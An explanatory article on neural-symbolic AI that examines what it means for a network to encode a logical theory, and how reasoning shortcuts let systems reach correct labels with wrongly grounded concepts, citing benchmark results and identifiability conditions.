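# What evidence shows that a neural network's internal states carry an intended symbolic meaning?

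## What does it mean to say that a network encodes a symbolic theory?

Neural-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with the explicit symbols and rules of formal logic. Some systems connect a network to a logical reasoner. Others consist of a single network that is meant to encode the logic itself. In both cases the designers hope for outputs that obey known rules, such as traffic law, and for decisions that a person can follow, because the rules are about pedestrians and red lights rather than millions of numbers. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes the aim as guaranteeing correct reasoning rather than scoring well on benchmarks.

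All of this assumes that the system's symbols mean what their names suggest. Correct answers are weak evidence for that, because a driving system can brake at all the right moments even if its "red light" symbol switches on for pedestrians. Researchers have meant several things by saying that a network encodes a theory, or that its states match the semantics of a logic, and what counts as better evidence depends on which meaning is intended.

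### States, symbols and rules

A neural network consists of units called neurons, each of which has a number called its activation. To update a neuron, the network multiplies the activation of every neuron connected to it by the weight of the connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a transfer function to the total. The simplest transfer function is a step, which makes the new activation 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The network's state is the list of all its activations at one moment, so a network of two neurons that take only the values 0 and 1 has four possible states. In a feed-forward network, activation travels only from input to output, while in a recurrent network the connections form loops and the state can keep changing. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to those in a set of examples.

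Propositional logic starts from atoms, simple statements such as "there is a pedestrian", and joins them with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, which determines whether each compound sentence is true. A knowledge base is a set of sentences that the system should satisfy. An interpretation that makes all of them true is called a model of the knowledge base, a sense unrelated to "model" in machine learning. One knowledge base entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. First-order logic adds objects and predicates that are true or false of them, so an interpretation must also specify a domain of objects and which predicates are true of which objects.

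*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving rule that a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule's three atoms allow eight interpretations. Four of these are models, because "pedestrian" and "red light" can take any values, and they determine the value of "stop". "Pedestrian" and "red light" are also concepts, meaning symbols with an intended meaning, but that meaning doesn't affect which interpretations are models. Swapping the two names throughout the rule leaves its models unchanged. The rule constrains which values the symbols can take together, so something else has to connect the symbols to actual pedestrians and red lights. Researchers call this connection grounding.

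### A separate reasoner, or one network

In the first common design, a network called the concept extractor takes the input, here a dashcam image, and outputs a probability for each concept. A separate inference layer applies the rules to these probabilities and produces the decision. Suppose the extractor gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, figures that Marconato and colleagues use, and treats the two as independent. A probabilistic inference layer computes

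$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}[(c,y) \models K]\; p(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ a decision, $c$ a combination of concept values and $K$ the knowledge base. The bracket equals 1 if the combination and the decision together satisfy the rules and 0 if they do not. (The general formula also has a normalising constant, which equals 1 here because the rule fixes one decision for every combination.) In words, the layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that go with "stop". Only the absence of both a red light and a pedestrian goes with "go", and its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system stops with probability 0.92. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) generalises the pattern: a logic selects interpretations, a network supplies a degree of belief in each, and inference aggregates the result.

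Other systems of this type reason differently. Logic Tensor Networks, for instance, replace true and false with degrees of truth, take the most probable combination of concepts and choose the decision that best satisfies the rules. The decision still comes from applying the rules to the concept outputs. Developers usually train such systems with labels only for the correct decisions, because labelling every concept in every image costs too much.

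The second design puts the logic into a single network, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe several ways of doing it. In one, which they call strong encoding, someone chooses the weights by hand. Their small example follows a logic program that states A as a fact and has two rules, C if A and C if B. The network has visible neurons A, B and C and a hidden neuron h, which has no symbolic meaning of its own. A has a bias of 1 and the other three have a bias of −1. A and B each feed h with weight 1, and h feeds C with weight 1. With a step function, A is always on after one update and B is always off, h turns on if A or B is on, and C turns on if h is on. From any starting point, the network settles in the state where A, h and C are on and B is off.

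Soft encoding lets training set the weights and adds a penalty for breaking the rules. A well-known version, the Semantic Loss, works with a network that outputs both the concepts and the decision. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum that the separate reasoner computes. If the correct decision is "stop" and the concept outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08; with 0.1 in place of 0.9, it rises to about 1.27. After training, the system no longer uses the rules, and the network produces its decision directly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a probabilistic reasoner gives a rule-breaking decision a probability of exactly zero, whereas a network trained with the Semantic Loss can output "red light" and "go" together unless its penalty reached zero in training. Even a zero penalty may not carry over to new images.

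Designers sometimes encode a theory in a third way, without intending any logic. Classifiers commonly end in a layer that selects the label with the highest activation. D'Avila Garcez and Odense observe that every network with such a layer encodes the knowledge base "exactly one of these labels is true", whatever its weights.

### From states to a set of interpretations

Hand-set weights, penalties and output layers look like very different ways for a network to contain a theory. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) proposed a single three-part definition to cover most of them.

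The encoding map $i$ assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. It assigns a set because a state rarely fixes the truth value of every atom. For example, if a network has neurons only for the atoms A and B, the state (0,1) stands for all interpretations in which A is false and B is true, whatever the values of the other atoms. The most familiar maps identify each atom with one neuron, but others use distributed atoms. In a network that compares two pictures of digits, for example, the pixel neurons determine which atom is in question ("this picture shows a smaller digit than that one") and an output neuron gives its truth value. Hidden neurons do not affect the map. The choice of map needs some restriction, because otherwise any network could encode any knowledge base.

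A state belongs to $X_{inf}$, the set of states that count, if some run of the network returns to it, or arbitrarily close to it, again and again. For a network that settles down, these are its stable states. For a feed-forward network with its input held fixed, they are the pairs of inputs and outputs. The definition also admits cycles, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez motivate with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see alternately as pointing outward and inward, with both readings legitimate. The definition excludes networks that diverge or behave chaotically.

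Each state in $X_{inf}$ now has its own set of interpretations, and an aggregation function, Agg, merges these into one. In the published examples it is always union or intersection. The outcome,

$$M_N = Agg(\{\, i(x) : x \in X_{inf} \,\}),$$

is the set of interpretations that the network $N$ as a whole represents. The knowledge base $L$ has its own set, $M_L$, the set of its models, and the definition compares the two. $N$ is a "neural model" of $L$ if $M_N$ is non-empty and lies inside $M_L$. It is a semantic encoding of $L$ if, in addition, $M_N$ gets all the consequences of $L$ right: $L$ entails another knowledge base $L'$ exactly when every interpretation in $M_N$ is a model of $L'$. In practice researchers prove the simpler condition $M_N = M_L$, which is sufficient. The longer wording exists for the sake of first-order logic, where a knowledge base with an infinite model has models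 of every infinite size, too many to form a set at all, so that no network could ever satisfy the equation.

Whether the hand-wired network with neurons A, B, h and C is a semantic encoding depends on how its rules are read. The network settles in one state, which stands for "A true, B false, C true". If the rules are read as a logic program, this is their only model, because an atom in a logic program is true only if some rule makes it true, and no rule makes B true. The network is then a semantic encoding. If the rules are read as ordinary propositional sentences ("if A then C", "if B then C", "A"), they also have a model in which B is true, which the network does not represent. The network is still a neural model of the sentences, but it is not a semantic encoding, because everything it represents makes "not B" true, which the sentences do not entail.

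The difference between union and intersection is easiest to see in the two-neuron network that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use as their first example. The neurons stand for A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection to itself of weight −1 and a connection to the other of weight −1.5, with a step function as before. From (0,0), both neurons receive a total of 2 and turn on. From (1,1), both receive 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and turn off. From (1,0) the totals are 1 and 0.5, and from (0,1) they are 0.5 and 1, so both states lead to (1,1). The network therefore ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1) wherever it starts. Neither state is a fixed point, but both recur forever, so they make up $X_{inf}$.

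The map sends (0,0) to the interpretations in which A and B are both false, and (1,1) to those in which both are true. The union of these two sets contains every interpretation in which A and B have the same truth value. These are the models of "A if and only if B", so $M_N = M_L$ and the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence. If $M_N were instead the intersection of the two sets, it would be empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. $M_N$ is required to be non-empty because an empty set would be a subset of the models of any knowledge base.

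Intersection is appropriate when each state carries only part of the information. In another example from the same paper, two neurons encode which of four objects, a to d, is being described, and two more encode the truth values of predicates $R_1$ and $R_2$ for that object. The network has four stable states, one for each object. The state for a encodes that both predicates hold of a, but carries no information about b, c and d. Intersecting the four states' sets of interpretations leaves a single interpretation, in which both predicates hold of a, b and c and neither holds of d. This is the only model of the intended knowledge base. Union would also include interpretations that are right about a but wrong about b, c and d. A claim that a network encodes a theory is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the map and the aggregation.

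### Degrees of fit

Trained networks rarely satisfy a knowledge base exactly, and data may contradict the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore define a fidelity measure, a function that takes a network (with its map and aggregation) and a knowledge base and returns a number between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if and only if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base, which is the weaker of the two relations.

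For networks that output probabilities, fidelity is the probability that the resulting truth assignment satisfies the theory. d'Avila Garcez and Odense give an example with three output neurons, whose values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 are the probabilities that the atoms $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are true. The theory is the single rule "$Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and not $Y_3$". If the atoms are treated as independent, the fidelity is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.192.

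A second example in the journal paper has an input that is on half the time and a knowledge base requiring exactly one of two outputs to be on. Both outputs are on with probability 0.16 and both are off with probability 0.21. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give the fidelity as 0.37, but that is the probability of breaking the rule, so the correct figure is 0.63. This is an average: the network satisfies the rule with probability 0.8 when the input is off and only 0.46 when it is on.

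In the fuzzy version, each rule has a range of acceptable degrees of truth, and the score falls with the distance from that range. Suppose "A or B" must be true to a degree of at least 0.75 and "not A or not B" to at least 0.5. When both atoms are true, the two-neuron network misses the second range by 0.5. When both are false, it misses the first by 0.75. The network's fidelity is its score on the worst rule in its worst state, which is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

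Under this definition, a labelled training set is itself a knowledge base, made of sentences such as "label 3 holds of this picture". An ordinary classifier's fidelity to that knowledge base is just its accuracy.

### Three claims under one phrase

Somebody who reports that a network's encoding matches the semantics of a logic may mean that the network's states satisfy the rules, which is what Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition expresses and what fidelity measures. They may instead mean that the symbols are grounded, so that "red light" is true when there is a red light in front of the car and false when there is none. Or they may mean that the network uses the symbols causally, so that its later computation depends on the state that carries "red light" in the way the rules prescribe. Satisfying the rules implies neither grounding nor causal use, as the networks already described show.

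A network can encode a theory even if its symbols are not grounded in the world. An untrained digit classifier with random weights and a layer that selects one label satisfies "exactly one label is true" on every picture, so its fidelity to that knowledge base is 1, but its label "3" has no connection with threes. The two-neuron network is even less connected to the world, since it has no input. We can read A as "the switch is closed" and B as "the lamp is on", or swap the two readings, and the proof that the network encodes "A if and only if B" stays the same.

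The same network also fails on causal use, as a short calculation with the published weights shows. If neuron A is held at 0 while B updates as usual, B receives a total of 2 or 1, so it turns on and stays on, the opposite of what "A if and only if B" requires. If A is held at 1, B switches on and off indefinitely. When the network is left alone, each neuron turns off only when both are on. The two agree because they compute the same function, not because either takes its value from the other. This doesn't undermine the proof, which concerns the states that the undisturbed network reaches, but the proof doesn't show that the network infers B from A. In the hand-wired logic program, the same kind of intervention gives the results that the rules for C prescribe. C turns on when A is held off and B is held on, and it turns off when both are held off.

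The two designs differ in which of these claims they settle in advance. With a separate reasoner, the decision uses the concept outputs by construction. In the driving example, changing the output for "red light" from 0.9 to 0 while leaving "pedestrian" at 0.2 lowers the probability of stopping from 0.92 to 0.2, because the image can affect the decision only through the concepts and the rule. The design does not settle how the extractor arrives at 0.9, or whether the concepts are correctly grounded. An extractor that systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights yields the same decisions under this rule as a correct one, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues add that the confusion carries over to whatever later relies on the concepts. For example, an engineer may prove formally that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof guarantees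 that it stops for actual pedestrians only if "pedestrian" is correctly grounded.

A network's design does not by itself settle either question. Suppose a network trained with the Semantic Loss gets every concept output and every decision right, so the rules hold and the concepts are grounded. No other part of the network takes the concept outputs as input, so setting "red light" to 0 doesn't change the decision. The decision may depend on an earlier hidden state that carries "red light", or on brake lights ahead and the posture of people at the kerb, and the outputs would be the same in either case. If the weights are set by hand, the wiring initially shows what the decision depends on, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that further training may make the encoded knowledge disappear and that no mathematical guarantee prevents this.

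## How can a system give the right answers with the wrong concepts?

In the earlier driving example, a separate reasoner applies the rule that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Training could leave the system's concept extractor with a systematic mistake, so that "red light" switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, and "pedestrian" never switches on. Only four situations are possible, so we can check the system's decision in each.

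| On the road | Correct concepts | Mistaken concepts | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | red light | stop |

The mistaken extractor gets the concepts wrong in two of the four situations but makes the right decision in all four. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut assigns the wrong concepts to inputs but still gives the right final answers under the rules.

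More images of the same kind can't expose the mistake, because every new image falls into one of the four rows. Both extractors therefore get a perfect score on a test set drawn from the same roads. The extractor's confidence doesn't expose the mistake either, because these systems tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts, according to the later overview by Marconato and colleagues. The system's explanations do show the mistake, but somebody has to compare them with the images. For example, the car will stop for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road and give a red light as the reason.

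The error affects decisions once engineers reuse the concepts under a different rule. For example, suppose an autonomous ambulance is allowed to cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If it uses the mistaken extractor and meets a pedestrian during an emergency, the extractor outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian". The result is "go", even though the rule is right and the reasoner applies it correctly. An extractor that swapped the two concepts instead of merging them would also make the ambulance wait at red lights it is allowed to cross.

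The overview describes a similar case from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. Because the task needs both objects, the system may swap the two concepts without hurting its performance, but the swap can cause problems when the concepts are reused in new tasks. The overview notes that a shortcut is harmless if nobody will ever reuse or inspect the concepts, since the decisions are as accurate as those of a correctly grounded system and still obey the rules.

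### Why label accuracy cannot choose the concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions. The extractor's concept distribution achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training set, and it differs from the true concept distribution. The likelihood in question is that of the labels, meaning the final answers that come with the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log p(y \mid x; K),$$

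where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $p(y \mid x; K)$ is the sum that the probabilistic reasoner computes. The first condition excludes extractors that still get some labels wrong, since more training or more examples could in principle improve those.

The argument that label accuracy cannot rule out shortcuts starts from ideal conditions, in which the labels contain no errors, the rules are correct, and every image has definite true concepts that determine its label. It also has three premises.

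First, training rewards only the final label. The reasoner computes the label's probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that fits it. For an image of a pedestrian labelled "stop", an extractor that puts all its probability on "pedestrian only" therefore gives the label a probability of 1, and so does one that puts it all on "red light only". The logarithm of that probability is 0 in both cases, the best possible value. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes the problem to the true concepts being unavailable during training, when the label is only a proxy for them.

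The rules must also map several concept combinations to the same label. In the driving example, three of the four combinations lead to "stop". *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that in digit addition, where the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, nine pairs add up to 10. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The driving rule has such a symmetry, since swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged. Only one combination leads to "go", so a correct decision on an image labelled "go" does require both concepts to be correct.

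The remaining premise is that the extractor is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment. Most of the theory makes the idealised assumption that the extractor can represent any function from images to concept probabilities. Real networks are more limited, but one that can recognise pedestrians and red lights separately can usually learn to treat them as one category.

A wrong extractor that fits the labels perfectly is now easy to construct. Write $f^*$ for the true assignment of concepts to images, $f$ for the learned one and $\beta$ for the inference layer. In the overview's version of the result, $f$ achieves the maximum likelihood exactly when

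$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x))$$

for practically every image $x$ in the data. Pick two concept combinations that have the same label, and let $f$ output one of them wherever $f^*$ outputs the other. The equation still holds, so $f$ is just as good as $f^*$ by the standard of training. The construction doesn't mention the number of examples, and it works equally well with infinitely many. Nor is there a limit on how wrong the concepts can be. The overview reports a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024) that, under rules of this kind, the loss measured on the concepts can grow without bound while the loss measured on the labels stays at zero.

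Label accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the right concepts from certain wrong ones. Training does not necessarily produce the wrong ones, because the right extractor also achieves maximum accuracy.

### Experiments with concept labels held back

To check whether an extractor has learned the intended concepts, researchers use datasets with concept labels, hide the labels during training and use them afterwards to score the extractor. They usually report F1, which for a single concept is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the extractor's positive outputs that are correct) and recall (the share of true occurrences that it finds). If the four situations in the driving table are equally common, the mistaken extractor has an F1 of 0.8 for "red light" and 0 for "pedestrian", or 0.4 on average, while its decisions score 1.

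*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes an experiment that removes perception from the problem. A small network received three bits as input and had to output the same three bits as concepts. The only label was the parity of the bits (whether an odd number are on), and the reasoner was DeepProbLog, the best-known system with a probabilistic inference layer. The network could have solved the task by copying its input, but each parity value fits four combinations of bits, and the network learned to output wrong combinations while predicting parity perfectly. The paper's confusion matrix, which has a row for each true combination and a column for each predicted one, shows these errors as entries off the diagonal.

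Marconato, Vergari and colleagues then repeated the parity task with three systems: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They also tested the systems on adding digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The training data covered every combination of concepts in both tasks. For each system, the researchers collected 30 runs that came close to the maximum likelihood and counted those with a shortcut. On parity, every run had one. On addition, the shares were 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. The extractor received both digits at once in these runs, so it could, for example, output them in the wrong order without changing the sum. Shortcuts disappeared in both tasks when the network had to process each input separately.

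Processing the digits separately was not enough when the training data lacked some combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then swap even and odd digits and still get the right sum, because 4 + 8 and 9 + 3, for example, both make 12. On a scale from 0 to 100, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on labels and 0.2 on concepts. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3, and DeepProbLog 85.1 and 0.1. Guessing digits at random would give a concept score of about 10. Scores close to zero mean that the networks had learned to tell the digits apart but almost always gave them the wrong names.

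The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with four possible actions and 21 concepts. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. A comparison system whose extractor learned directly from concept labels scored 60.3 on concepts, a rough indication of how hard they are to recognize in these images. Adding concept labels to DeepProbLog's training raised its concept score to 60.5 but lowered its action score to 68.2. Choosing between the two versions by action score would therefore favor the one with much worse concepts. That version's confusion matrices show that, for some actions, it mapped all the true combinations of concepts to a single predicted combination.

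### The rsbench suite

These early studies used few, scattered tasks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tasks with three new ones in a suite called rsbench. The suite also includes software that generates new data and a program that counts a task's possible shortcuts before any training. The tasks cover arithmetic, logic and driving. In Kand-Logic, for example, each input is a set of pictures of coloured shapes, and the label is whether the pictures follow the same pattern. If either colour or shape alone is enough to determine the answer, a system can confuse the two. SDD-OIA has the same actions and concepts as BDD-OIA, but its traffic scenes are computer-generated, so researchers can control what appears in them.

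Bortolotti and colleagues also tested three systems that have no built-in rules. The first, a concept-bottleneck network, predicts concepts and then computes the label from them with a learned linear layer. The researchers gave it a small number of concept labels in training. The other two were a plain network and one built on CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions. Neither outputs concepts, so the researchers extracted them from the hidden activations with TCAV, which they warn can add noise. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, first for labels and then for concepts. The last column gives the label score on SDD-OIA after the researchers changed the traffic rules to let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

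| System | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept-bottleneck network | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

No system scored above 61 on concepts. CLIP had the highest label score in the table, 99 on Kand-Logic, but its concept score there was 32. The suite also measures collapse, the share of possible concept values that a system never outputs. The mistaken driving extractor has a collapse of 0.5 because it outputs only two of the four combinations. DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.61 on MNIST-EvenOdd, and its confusion matrix shows that it solved the task with roughly half of the ten digits. Collapse is harder to repair than a swap.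 An engineer with a few labelled examples can swap the names of two digits back, but renaming can't separate two digits that the extractor reports as a 6.

The last column gives the results of an experiment based on the ambulance example. Under the emergency rules, DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10, even though Logic Tensor Networks had a slightly lower concept score. The average over all concepts therefore did not predict the size of the loss, presumably because the loss depends more on whether the new rules treat the confused concepts differently. The other three systems learn how to reach a decision instead of applying a rule that engineers can replace, so their losses don't cleanly test whether concepts can be reused.

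### Are shortcuts a fault of training?

Marconato, Teso and Passerini report that, when they wrote, researchers generally believed the rules secured good concepts and any problems were "learning artifacts" caused by imperfect training. If so, a better optimiser or longer training should remove these problems.

Further training on the same objective cannot fix a shortcut in the strict sense, because the extractor is already at a maximum of that objective and the objective permits the mistake. The clearest evidence comes from runs with nearly perfect label accuracy, such as the 30 runs per system on parity and addition, and the Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd. Ordinary training failures would also probably leave a mixture of right and wrong concepts, whereas a concept score of 0.2 is far below what guessing would achieve.

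Some of the published results do not pass this test. DeepProbLog's action score of 71.4 on BDD-OIA is well short of perfect, so its extractor may not have reached a maximum, and some of its wrong concepts may be ordinary errors. The problem also lies partly in the data. Annotators had marked many of the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent, and predictions for that action collapsed even when DeepProbLog had concept labels to learn from. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the labels of MNIST-EvenOdd in 2023 but only 66 in rsbench, which suggests that details of the training set-up made a large difference. In these cases the decisions were better than the concepts, but we can't tell from them how much of the problem is ambiguity in the rules and how much is poor optimisation.

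In an experiment from the 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues, systems saw three pairs of digits and had to predict the sum, the product or both. With the Semantic Loss, training on sums alone gave a label score of 99.5 and a concept score of 0.0. Training on products alone gave a label score of 100 and a concept score of 76.1, and the confusion matrix showed that the network never recognised one of the digits. Training on both gave 100 and 99.8. The images and the type of network were the same throughout, so the network could recognise the digits and the optimiser could find the right solution. The difference was that the two labels together excluded the wrong assignments. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also reached concept scores above 98 when they learned both tasks, although their label scores on sums alone had been below 70.

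The training objective permits wrong concepts but doesn't require them, so which solution a run reaches depends on how the training goes. About one in six of the Semantic Loss runs on digit addition avoided a shortcut, but a developer could not identify those runs from the label score. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications. Several of the benchmark tasks exist because they allow shortcuts, so they are weak evidence of how often shortcuts occur elsewhere.

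### Learned rules and pretrained networks

In the standard design, an extractor learns its concepts through fixed rules. Work from 2025 and 2026 has studied variations on this design, including systems that also learn the rules. The overview reports that learning the rules creates many more ways to be right for the wrong reasons. In its example, a system is given two digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The training data contain every arrangement of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. If 0 stands for even and 1 for odd, a system that learns to subtract the second value from the first gets every training example right, because 0 − 0 and 1 − 1 are 0 and 1 − 0 is 1. On the missing arrangement it outputs −1, which is not a valid answer. Concept labels help less here than with fixed rules, since a system can have accurate concepts and still learn the wrong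 rule.

Another variation takes the concepts from a large pretrained network instead of learning them from the final labels. This may help because a network probably has to separate colours from shapes to match millions of images with their captions, and its training data includes the words "pedestrian" and "red light" in contexts that have nothing to do with stopping a car. Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that such networks supply good concepts in some domains. However, they also cite findings from 2025 that networks trained on images and text can miss basic visual concepts, and the August 2026 revision of their overview still leaves open whether these networks have reasoning shortcuts of their own.

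*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two approaches. In one, a network learns to recognise symbols through Scallop, a system that trains networks by way of a logic program. In the other, Google's Gemini is prompted to recognise the symbols, and a program computes the answer from them. In cases where Scallop gave the right answer and Gemini the wrong one, human judges still mostly disagreed with Scallop's symbols. Scallop's advantage in those cases came overwhelmingly from symbols that were not in the input but happened to lead to the correct output, which the paper calls "symbol hallucination". In one example from CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple objects, both systems misjudged an object's size, but Scallop still got the right answer because the program happened not to use the object Scallop had misjudged.

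Symbol hallucination is a broader category than reasoning shortcuts. The definition of a shortcut assumes correct rules, while symbol hallucination also includes cases where the program is imperfect and only a wrong symbol can produce the right answer. In this comparison, the trained network had this problem rather than the prompted one, although the overview presents it as a problem of prompted language models. This fits the general argument, because nobody had adjusted the prompted network to make its final answers correct. Its mistakes about symbols therefore did not tend to cancel out and were more likely to lead to wrong answers.

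Pretraining offers less protection if developers then train the concepts with final labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts. Each image is represented by 2,048 fixed numbers, and only a small two-layer network on top of them learns the concepts. The fixed features limit what that network can distinguish, but it can still learn to output "red light" for the features of a pedestrian, and training on the final label would not penalize this error. The paper therefore uses concept F1 as its main measure and also reports task accuracy. It computes concept F1 from the small network's outputs, before any reasoning that uses the correct label, because a reasoner given the label "go" can fill in "no pedestrian" and "no red light" regardless of what the network detected.

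## When do the data and the rules force the right concepts?

Some tasks allow no shortcuts, because only the intended concepts can produce the right labels. A system that gets every label right on such a task must have learned those concepts. Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules, its training data and the design of the extractor, so developers can often check before training.

### Four digits and a few sums

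Suppose a system has to read handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and its only training labels are the sums of pairs of digits. The extractor reads each picture separately. A concept remapping α maps each true digit to the digit the extractor outputs. If the extractor reads every 1 as a 2, then α(1) = 2. The intended remapping leaves every digit unchanged.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* starts from two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. A remapping fits them if α(0) + α(3) = 3 and α(1) + α(2) = 3. There are four possible values for α(0), each of which determines α(3), and four for α(1), each of which determines α(2), so 16 remappings fit. Eight of these are one-to-one, meaning that they never merge two digits into one. More sums reduce the number:

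| Sums in the training data | Remappings that fit | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3 | 16 | 8 |
| The same, and 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The same, and 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces α(0) = 0 and therefore α(3) = 3. The extractor can still read 1 and 2 correctly, swap them, report them as 0 and 3, or report them as 3 and 0. All four remappings agree on 0 and 3, so a perfect score on these sums is good evidence that the system has the right concepts of 0 and 3, but not of 1 and 2. Adding the sum 1 + 1 = 2 to the data forces α(1) = 1, which leaves only the intended remapping.

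In general, let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in a training case and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. A remapping is a shortcut if it differs from the intended one and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every $g$ in the training data, so that the rule gives the same label before and after remapping. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the number of shortcuts as

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\} \; - \; 1,$$

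where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of remappings that the extractor could learn and supp(G) is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. The sum counts the remappings that fit, and the final −1 takes out the intended one. The original formula, from the 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues, lacks the −1, so there a task without shortcuts has a count of 1 instead of 0.

The number of remappings grows very quickly if the extractor can remap whole combinations of concepts freely. When the data cover every combination, each label that fits M combinations multiplies this number by Mᴹ. In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", which gives 3³ = 27 remappings, 26 of them shortcuts. For the parity of three bits, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings.

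### From a count of zero to a guarantee

The formula again assumes that the rules and labels are correct and that definite true concepts determine the label. It also counts only remappings that always send a given combination of true concepts to the same predicted combination. This leaves out an extractor that reports pedestrians as "pedestrian" by day and "red light" by night, or that divides its probability between the two. A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which the overview presents, extends the guarantee to these cases. If the count is zero and the inference layer has a property called extremality, every extractor that achieves the maximum likelihood reports the intended concepts on the training distribution.

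Extremality means that splitting probability between two combinations with different labels lowers the probability of the top label. Probabilistic reasoners and the Semantic Loss have this property, but Logic Tensor Networks have it only with certain fuzzy operators. For example, if an extractor puts 0.6 on a pair of digits that sums to 3 and 0.4 on a pair that sums to 2, a probabilistic reasoner gives the label 3 a probability of 0.6. An extractor at the maximum must give the correct label a probability of 1, so every combination it gives any probability must lead to that label. If one of those combinations were wrong, we could use it to build a fixed remapping that also fits the labels, and the count would not have been zero.

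Real systems only come close to the maximum. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied what follows from nearly perfect labels when one network reads *k* inputs separately. They require that repeating a concept *k* times gives a different label for each concept. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 have different sums, but the parity of two bits does not, because two 0s and two 1s both have even parity. Under this condition, the concept error is at most proportional to the *k*-th root of the label error as the label error approaches zero. For pairs of digits with a label error of 1%, the bound therefore allows a concept error of around 10%, ignoring the constant factor. Guaranteeing half the concept error requires at least four times as many pairs.

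### Shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem

Larger tasks have too many remappings to list by hand. *Constraint-Based Analysis* treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values that meet a set of conditions. The variables are the network's outputs, the values are the concept names, and the conditions are the rules applied to the training cases. The paper's algorithm first checks that the intended assignment meets every condition. It then excludes that assignment and runs the solver to find another. If the solver proves that none exists, the task has no shortcuts.

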